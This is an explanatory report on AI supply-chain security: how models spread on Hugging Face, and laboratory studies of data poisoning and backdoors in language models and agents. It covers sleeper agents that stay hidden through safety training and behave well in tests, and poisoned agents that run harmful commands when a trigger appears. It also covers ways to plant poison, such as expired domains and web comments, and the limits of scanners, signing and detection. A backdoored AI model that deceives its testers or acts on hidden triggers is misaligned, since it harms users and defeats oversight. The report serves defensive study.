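Longpre and colleagues listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, from June 2020 to August 2025. The lists contained only 2,875 different models, because many stayed on for a long time. These were about 0.15% of the models on the hub but accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

Some of these downloads are automated and don't reflect anyone's choice of model. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, test it automatically with a small old model, and each test can add a download. To reduce this effect, the researchers also analyzed models less than a year old separately. Ten accounts had about 53% of the downloads of these newer models in the year to August 2025. The largest share, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, one of the groups that convert other people's models. DeepSeek had 9.6%.

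Downloads were even more concentrated before late 2022, when the top 100 developers had over 90% of them. Image generators then drew in thousands of hobbyists, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from about 20% to over half. Concentration began to rise again in 2025.

Most models get very little attention. Wu and colleagues found 967,002 models that were at least six months old and larger than 300 megabytes, and 93% of them had at most one like.

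### Tracing flagged models into other software

In October 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged as unsafe. The researchers searched GitHub code and Hugging Face Spaces for the models' exact names. They also looked for derivative models that listed a flagged model as their parent.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
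|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |
| Derivative models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |

These figures measure possible exposure rather than harm. A program that names a model may never be run, and the most frequently mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Flagged models aren't necessarily malicious, either. The one with the most derivatives was YOLO11, an image-recognition model published by its developer, Ultralytics. On the other hand, the search missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name as it runs.

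A sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads shows how widely a single model can spread. Its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and it had 24 derivatives. One of the repositories was for an automation tool that its developers also distribute as a ready-made package, so people who installed the package may never have heard of the classifier.

The researchers then examined 1,156 program files that used flagged models. They found 553 places where the code loaded such a model without the safeguard relevant to its flag. None of the recurring code patterns included a check on where the model came from.

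Only 43 of the 419 derivatives (about 10%) were themselves flagged. The true share may be higher because the scanner had not checked some derivatives, including most of the sentiment classifier's. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged, so most of the known problems did not come from the parent.

This is poor evidence about learned backdoors, because the flags mostly concern code that runs when someone loads a file. A developer who fine-tunes a model normally saves the result in new files that don't contain such code, although it may already have run on the developer's computer. But a learned backdoor can pass into a converted copy and sometimes survives further training. The scanner also doesn't check for poisoned data. So derivatives could inherit backdoors much more often than 10% of the time, or there could be almost no backdoors to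 inherit.

### How often people copy altered models

Openly altered models give a better idea of how quickly changed parameters can spread. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes models from which someone has removed the safety training. It counted 3,471 originals published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original.

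The number of copies per original varied widely. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals that other people turned into about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged just under two.

Most people who alter models don't republish other people's models. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 of them with a partly automated system and takes requests from the public. Another belongs to a student developer and holds more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Student uploads can therefore matter, although this student's reach comes from converting other people's models in bulk.

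An increase in uploads did not seem to cause the growth in use. In November 2025 a new tool made it much easier to remove safety training, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338. But the number of new GitHub applications using models altered this way had started climbing months earlier, when it became easier to install them through Ollama. Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face.

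The people who make these models advertise their changes, and users want those changes, so the models are not evidence of hidden backdoors. Ordinary models may have more or fewer copies. GPT-5 sorted the repositories and no one checked its accuracy, so the counts are approximate.

Copies make a model harder to remove. One of the three big accounts, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says the account's 936 copies are still available elsewhere. That is plausible, but it doesn't report how many it found. The clearest example is the malicious GGUF file that remained on Ollama after Hugging Face disabled the original.

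Labels also become less reliable as models pass from one uploader to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive in derivatives, even when the original had a restrictive commercial licence. If uploaders often fail to pass on a licence, which has legal force, they are unlikely to be more careful with a note about where the training data came from.

### Unused uploads and trusted converters

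Suppose a reward scheme led students to upload 100,000 extra models that were about as popular as the hub's little-used ones. Going by Longpre and colleagues' totals, models with fewer than 200 downloads averaged roughly 50 each. If the new models contained malicious code at the rate Zhao and colleagues found in 2024, one in 7,800, about 13 would be malicious, with some 650 downloads between them. The most popular Qwen2 fake had 28,412 downloads. The real rate among students is unknown, but it would have to be more than 40 times higher for their malicious models to match that fake's downloads.

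A tampered file from a popular converter could be much worse. Thousands of people might download it within days, because they trust the account or because their software offers it by default. Some would build products on it, and others would convert it again without naming the source. If someone discovered the tampering, the hub could not trace every copy, and a company in DoorDash's position might need months to replace the model.

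A bad upload can start among the unused models and reach a large audience once a popular account converts it. Accounts that accept conversion requests are especially exposed to this risk, since strangers choose much of what they publish under their names. Rewards for uploads would give these accounts more unknown models to choose from. Rewards for downloads would give uploaders a reason to request conversions, if downloads of the converted copies counted towards their totals.

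The concentration of downloads makes checking more practical. On average, only about ten new models a week entered Longpre and colleagues' weekly top 200, so a small team could examine each one closely. It would have to work fast, since a fake like Open-OSS can top the trending page within a day, and half of all downloads would still fall outside the team's list.

A university or city could apply the same idea to its own scheme by giving every release a basic check and saving the expensive one for the few that exceed, say, 1,000 downloads or that a large converter wants to republish. Most student models would never need the expensive check.

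## Experiments on poisoned data and backdoored models

None of the cases reported on Hugging Face involved a learned backdoor, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. These measure how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor, or how long the backdoor lasts, at three points in the supply chain: the shared dataset, the base model and the derivative model. They can show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it or whether a reward would make it more common, because the researchers do the poisoning themselves.

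### How many documents it takes

The largest study of poisoned training data is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran each set-up three times.

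The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. Bigger models were trained on more ordinary text, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. Some of the smaller models got half or twice as much text per parameter.

To test the backdoor, the team gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly worse writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The models wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

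The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or about one token in 620,000. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The last column of this table shows how many documents of the same length such a share would require.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
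|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents gets no harder as the dataset grows, whereas doubling the dataset would double the attacker's work if the attack needed a fixed share. A larger dataset may even make a fixed-number attack easier, because a developer who collects more text from more strangers gives the attacker more places to put the documents.

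Spot checks also become nearly useless. The largest training set would contain about 155 million documents if each were 1,680 tokens long. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This last test most closely resembles what happens on a model hub, where people fine-tune a base model on datasets they found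 online.

The main result is narrow because the backdoor in the models trained from scratch produced harmless gibberish, and the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, not by the number of documents they could write. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the study makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

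### When dilution works and when it backfires

For ordinary bad data, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training text was corrupted. They then measured how much worse the poisoned model was at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed the formula

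Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε (epsilon) is the corrupted share of the training text, and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. Both numbers changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so no single share is tolerable for every model. The corrupted shares were larger than those in backdoor studies, and there was no trigger.

If a reward scheme such as course credit brings in a thousand carelessly made datasets, a developer can limit the damage by mixing them with plenty of good text, but this may do little against one dataset that contains a backdoor.

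Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user with a particular name asked for the name of a bird and got one that fell out of use after the 19th century. When the researchers asked general questions under that user's name, the model answered like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. They repeated the experiment with 20,000 extra examples in which other users got modern bird names, and the rate rose to 71.9%.

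The likely reason is that the 600 examples alone did not show whether the old-fashioned answers depended on the user or on the questions being about birds. The extra, clean examples ruled out the second explanation.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With Google's Gemma, cutting them from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same reduced the rate from 77.3% to 7.7%. Adding clean data also had a smaller effect on harmful behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues used examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean data raised the share of harmful answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present.

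These experiments on making derivative models show a weakness in an obvious safety test. In that test, an examiner fine-tunes a small model on a submitted dataset and approves the dataset if nothing looks odd. A dataset could pass and still plant a backdoor once a developer combined it with other datasets.

### Getting poisoned data into a shared dataset

Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get documents into the training data. Others have studied that step separately, first for pictures.

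Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and serve different pictures. Abandoned account names on Hugging Face create much the same weakness. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets, which is about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M.

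The researchers bought some of the expired domain names but did not poison any public data. From the requests they received, they identified over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, across the ten datasets. They also altered 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified a picture they had chosen in 60% of cases.

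They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, and found none. The search was difficult because pictures on the web change constantly. By August 2022, about 183 million of the pictures in LAION-400M no longer matched the originals closely. The team checked a few thousand sites, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. This is only moderate evidence that there hadn't been an attack, because a real one would be hard to spot among so many innocent changes.

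Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended, which let a user confirm that a picture is the one the dataset's makers saw. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no such checks.

For text, the clearest estimate comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They asked how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in the data used to train a language model. Comments must pass three hurdles:

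1. The page must have a comment section. About 3.4% of 181,857 pages in a large public web archive did.
2. The comment must survive when software extracts the plain text from the page. In simulations, 71.9% did.
3. The page must pass the filters that developers use to remove junk. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages did.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is a lot for a person but feasible for a program. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they did not work because the extracted text did not include them.

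The true rate for comments is probably lower than 0.13%, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites. Their figure therefore does not account for moderators who delete spam or sites that refuse comments from strangers. Combining their estimate directly with the finding about 250 documents would also be a mistake, because their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the other study were 1,680 tokens long.

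Rewards probably matter most at this step. Someone who publishes a dataset under their own account doesn't have to get past moderators or hope that an archive picks up the right page, and developers download the whole file on purpose. An official award could draw their attention to the dataset, and a scheme such as the one proposed by Beijing's Zhongguancun district would pay the supplier when a company bought it. But a supplier with a registered company and a bank account is much easier to trace than an anonymous commenter.

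### Harmful actions are harder to plant than gibberish

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came closer to a realistic attack on a base model. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then gave the models a full course of clean training to make them agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger.

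It survived the clean training, and the larger models were more vulnerable. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 tasks and counted a task as a success for the attacker if any attempt produced the command:

| Model size | First type of trigger | Second type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

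The 92.7% figure applies to only one type of trigger, and the chance of success on a single attempt is lower. Still, a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times, and an attacker may need only one success. Models trained without the poison never produced the command, and the poisoned models did so in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

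The dose was about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish study. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses on the 4-billion-parameter model, using only the second type of trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the command appeared in 1.4% of tasks. These documents were short, so they totaled about 500,000 tokens, close to the total for the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish.

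Even the 1.4% is uncertain, because the researchers trained only one model at each of the smaller doses. A dose twenty times as large gave 0.8%, which makes sense only as chance variation. The safest conclusion is that a few hundred thousand poisoned tokens can make a small model behave harmfully on occasion, but nobody has shown that they can make it do so reliably. The experiment also doesn't test whether a fixed number of documents is enough for this kind of attack, because the researchers trained all three models on the same amount of text.

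### Does later training remove a backdoor?

If further training reliably removed backdoors, a poisoned dataset or base model would matter much less.

The best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately trained backdoors into language models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour to train it away. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they behaved well in tests and kept the backdoor. The experiment represents a base model whose own maker has tampered with it, and can't show that an outsider could do the same with a few web pages.

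Later results are mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Graf and colleagues used planted comments to make base models favour one company over a rival, but ordinary assistant training removed much of the effect. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

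Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with backdoors surviving better in larger models. The results may differ because Graf and colleagues planted a general preference, which shows up in ordinary conversation, where later training can change it. A backdoor stays hidden during clean training because its trigger never appears. But the two teams also used different doses and measures, and mostly different model sizes, so it is too early to say how a leading model would behave.

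For derivative models, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the clearest figures. They planted a backdoor in three coding models and then did what an unsuspecting developer might do. They fine-tuned each model on clean programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. At each stage they tested 100 cases with the trigger present:

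| Model size | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Each change in the last column is a single case out of 100, so it could easily be chance. There is no clear trend with size.

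A 7% success rate can still be useful to an attacker, who can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The low rate would also make the backdoor harder for the developer to discover, since most tests would fail to set it off even with the right trigger.

Other experiments also show that fine-tuning helps against backdoors but is unreliable. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that existing types of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. Backdoors may survive better than these figures suggest, because an attacker can try to design one that lasts.

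Defenders can also fine-tune a model to remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested an unusual method on Qwen3-8B that doesn't require the defender to know the hidden trigger. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the first backdoor would disappear too.

Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Fifteen of the originals remained at full strength. In other experiments, the old trigger began to set off the new behaviour, which would be a problem if the defender had chosen a harmful one. The second stage, in which the model learned to ignore the known trigger, removed almost all the remaining original backdoors.

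This is encouraging, but the experiments used one fairly small model and backdoors that the same team had designed. A defender would also find it hard to know whether the treatment had worked, because the researchers' check depended on knowing the original trigger.

These results apply only to people who train the model further. Converting a model to another format may disturb a backdoor by chance, but users have no reason to rely on that. These fine-tuning experiments also can't be used to predict how merging two models affects a backdoor in one of them.

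### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A dataset can also affect a model when nothing in it looks wrong. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes said cats.

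Cloud and colleagues found that this works only if the teacher and student start from the same base model. A person reading the lists of numbers would find no mention of an animal, but the numbers apparently carry slight traces of the teacher's preference that only a closely related model picks up.

That condition is common on model hubs, where thousands of derivatives share a base such as Qwen or Llama and people often use one model to write training data for another. The experiment therefore represents the sharing of a dataset between models in the same family. The traits in the animal tests were harmless, and the researchers did not study whether anyone passes on traits deliberately.

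Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In open-weight models, they found it only when they fine-tuned the student with an adapter, not when they retrained the whole model, and it was strongest with medium-sized adapters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student chose wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time when these instructions matched the ones used in training and 12.9% of the time without them.

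This may not explain every case. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses adapters.

Experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest another reason for caution, which is that a trait that seems not to have passed from teacher to student may appear later, when someone adds more data. A teacher that always answered in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that an ordinary version of the same model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained that name. These students also used adapters.

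Suppose a student asks a customised version of Qwen to write 10,000 arithmetic exercises and submits them for course credit. The exercises may all be correct, and she may not know that the model had a hidden trait. An examiner could read every line without finding a problem, but could also ask her to record which model wrote the exercises, which would take her a few seconds. Anyone worried about inherited traits could then use the dataset to train a model from a different family.

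## How well scanning, signing and provenance records work

Examiners also need tools, because reading alone can miss a hidden trait. The available tools check four things about a model: whether its files contain malicious code, whether the named publisher released exactly these files, how it was made, and whether it hides a behaviour. Passing one check is weak evidence about the other three.

### Is there malicious code in the files?

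File scanners look for suspicious instructions in a model's files, usually without running them. *DITTO* (2026) describes three popular ones. ModelScan works mainly from a list of forbidden operations, Fickling from a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan from both. A scanner that uses a forbidden list misses anything left off the list, while one that uses a permitted list flags harmless but unusual files.

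Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, ran three scanners on 135 test cases they had made, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, searched 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and checked how many the existing scanners caught.

| Scanner | Malicious test cases caught (of 70) | Harmless test cases flagged (of 65) | Test cases without a verdict (of 135) | Share of the 41 malicious uploads caught |
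|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 | 93% |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 | 80% |
| PickleScan | not tested | not tested | not tested | 56% |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 | 29% |

ModelScan gave no verdict on half of the cases, including 48 malicious ones, but its verdicts on the rest were all correct. ModelAudit caught every malicious case but also flagged nearly every harmless one. Lan and colleagues point out that these warnings had a basis, because the harmless files used custom features that can run code. A bank might want a warning about every such file, but a hub with three million repositories could not investigate them all.

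The three scanners ranked in the same order on the artificial test cases and the real uploads, so the differences between them are probably genuine.

The percentages in the last column are probably too high. Ali and Case found the 41 models with their own tool, ModelShield, so the total excludes any malicious models it missed. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and one of those is apparently the fake Qwen2 model from March.

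ModelShield runs each model in a controlled environment and records what the model does to the computer. It raised no false alarms on an independent set of test models, but it can't detect malicious code that stays inactive during the test. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the warnings from an earlier tool of this type were false, because it could not distinguish malicious uses of ordinary system operations from innocent ones.

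Half of ModelShield's scans finished within 12.3 seconds. At that speed, one machine would take about 15 months to scan all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, and 30 machines would take about two weeks. The actual time would be longer because some models take much longer to scan, but a large company could afford the computing.

Scanners disagree about other kinds of AI files too. *After the Party* (2026) examined 61,990 add-ons for the AI agent program OpenClaw, each checked by the same three scanners. At least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags meant "suspicious" rather than "malicious", so some of the disagreement may come from the scanners applying different standards.

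Hugging Face displays scanners' results beside a model's files, and these results can mislead people. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found both missed threats and false alarms. None of the hub's scanners supported Skops, a format Hugging Face promotes as secure, and one could report "No issue" for a format it did not support. A user would naturally assume the file had passed a check. Displaying "not checked" instead would take almost no work.

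A safer file format such as Safetensors can do more than a scanner, because it removes the opportunity to run code when a computer loads the file. But it protects only that step, so it doesn't help if the repository also contains a malicious program or a poisoned chat template.

### A screening example

Malicious models are so rare that even an excellent scanner would mostly raise false alarms. The November scan found five bad repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files. Suppose that a scanner catches 99% of bad repositories and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, and much better than those in the table above. One full scan would then produce:

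- true alarms: 5 × 0.99 ≈ 5
- false alarms: 226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226

Only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Now suppose that a reward scheme doubles the number of harmless uploads and attracts no attackers at all:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current number of repositories | 5 | 226 | 2.1% |
| Twice as many harmless repositories | 5 | 453 | 1.1% |
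| Same, with half the false-alarm rate | 5 | 226 | 2.1% |

If each alarm takes a reviewer an hour, the extra uploads add about 226 hours of work, or roughly six weeks for one person. Hugging Face could pay for that, but the greater danger is that it won't and tired reviewers will start dismissing alarms without checking them properly.

*MalTotal* (2026) describes a search of 120,000 GitHub repositories for malicious code. The tool flagged 1,553, and reviewers judged 32.2% of these to be false alarms. That share is far lower than in the example, mainly because malicious repositories were much more common. The researchers found 564 previously unknown ones, about one in 213 of the repositories searched, even after excluding hundreds that were openly labelled as security research or something similar.

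*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text meant to manipulate AI coding tools. Of 1,019 items first labelled as attacks, only 32 (about 3%) kept that label after human review.

A second scanner can help only if it makes different mistakes. In Lan and colleagues' test, ModelAudit also flagged every harmless case that Fickling flagged. Acting only on cases that both scanners flagged would have cut false alarms from 60 to 50 but missed ten malicious cases. Running the flagged models in isolation, as ModelShield does, would probably help more, since it examines what a file does rather than what it contains.

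### Did the named publisher release these files?

A publisher can sign a model so that users can check where it came from. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works with Sigstore, a widely used signing system. The publisher's software computes a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and signs it. The user's software computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches the signed one.

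OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the files in a model's folder. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, already uses it for the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). But checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step, so many users presumably skip it.

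Signing would work well against the takeover of abandoned account names, which Unit 42 exploited. A stranger could register a departed developer's name but could not produce the developer's signature. But the user's software would have to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can sign a model under their own name and the signature will be valid.

A signed model can still have a backdoor. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages would still sign it, and a dishonest developer can sign a model they backdoored on purpose. Like two-factor login, signing mainly protects against impersonation.

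The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings. Signing the whole release closes that gap and would be worthwhile even if it were inconvenient, because the poisoned templates found in November were outside the weights.

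Derivative models are harder to verify. Every change to a model requires a new fingerprint and signature, and computing the fingerprint of a very large model is slow, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). When a model is compressed, the original developer signs one file and people at home run another, a problem summed up in the title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Whoever compressed the model can sign the copy, but the signature doesn't show that they compressed it faithfully.

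### How was the model made?

A provenance record from a trustworthy source can show where a model came from. Formats cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* include CycloneDX's bill of materials for machine learning, which lists the models and datasets behind a product, and a draft internet standard for signed records that run from the training data to the model's output.

Provenance records would be most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If a popular dataset turned out to be poisoned, a hub with good records could list every model trained on it and warn their users.

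Records are much less useful for discovering the problem. A record may correctly name a dataset that nobody knows is poisoned, just as the malicious keyv releases had valid records. Records for models can also be hard to verify, because many people train models on their own machines. If a student writes that she used only one public dataset, her university has only her word for it unless she trained the model on a system that kept its own log.

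Even the documentation of leading models has gaps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that developers' efforts to filter harmful material from training data were hard to compare, because model cards often did not state how much data the developers had removed. The paper also lists tracing models' origins as an unsolved technical problem.

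### Does the model hide a behaviour?

Microsoft has developed one of the more practical tests for learned backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs a model's parameters but not its training data, and requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that implanted the backdoor.

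The scanner has the model generate about 500 pieces of text and looks for recurring fragments. It then adds the most suspicious fragments to ordinary questions and checks whether any sharply changes the answers. It doesn't always need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces one fixed response | 41 | 36 |
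| Backdoor that makes the model write insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team planted 45 of the 47 backdoors itself and downloaded the other two backdoored models from Hugging Face.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in 18. At a 20% rate, a scan of 226,310 harmless models would flag more than 45,000. The true rate is probably much lower, but to show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, the team would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

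Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the company's scanner works best when a backdoor's trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that trigger open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, are harder to detect. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that also handle images, and the scanner can't examine a model that is available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a larger defence.

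The method also depends on the backdoor appearing in the text the model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a request rather than by fixed words, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test did not cover Microsoft's complete scanner, but the result suggests that the scanner could easily miss such a backdoor.

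Other methods have similar limits:

- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined the parameters without running the model. The method correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models. It failed in both cases where the attacker had prepared for it.
- Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find out what sets it off. Their methods worked on simple backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.
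- *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a set of poisoned models for testing defences when the training data is unavailable. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a similar benchmark, reports that some methods could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

An unexplained warning still has some value, because a company choosing between two similar models could take the one without a warning. But it would be unfair to withdraw a student's credit because of a warning that nobody could explain.

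### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tests may never catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice.

In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it. The bank wants to know whether such a key exists for the model it received.

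One of their results applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes that the bank can submit applications and see the decisions but cannot look inside the model. Without the key, the bank has no practical way to find even one application on which the tampered model and the original disagree. The proof relies on the security of digital signatures, so finding such an application would be as hard as forging a signature.

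The other result is stronger but covers fewer models. Here the bank has everything, including the parameters and the training data. For any test *T* that a computer can run in a reasonable time,

Pr[*T* flags an honest model] ≈ Pr[*T* flags a tampered model]

where Pr means "the probability that" and the difference is too small to matter. A test that flagged 2% of honest models would also flag about 2% of tampered ones, so it would be no better than picking models at random.

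This proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training, or at least the random numbers used in it. The proof covers only two simple types of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, and does not extend to language models, which have many layers.

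The theorem means that a scan that finds no backdoor can't prove a stranger's model is safe, at least for the types of model the theorem covers. Some backdoors can still be detected, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones it was tested on.

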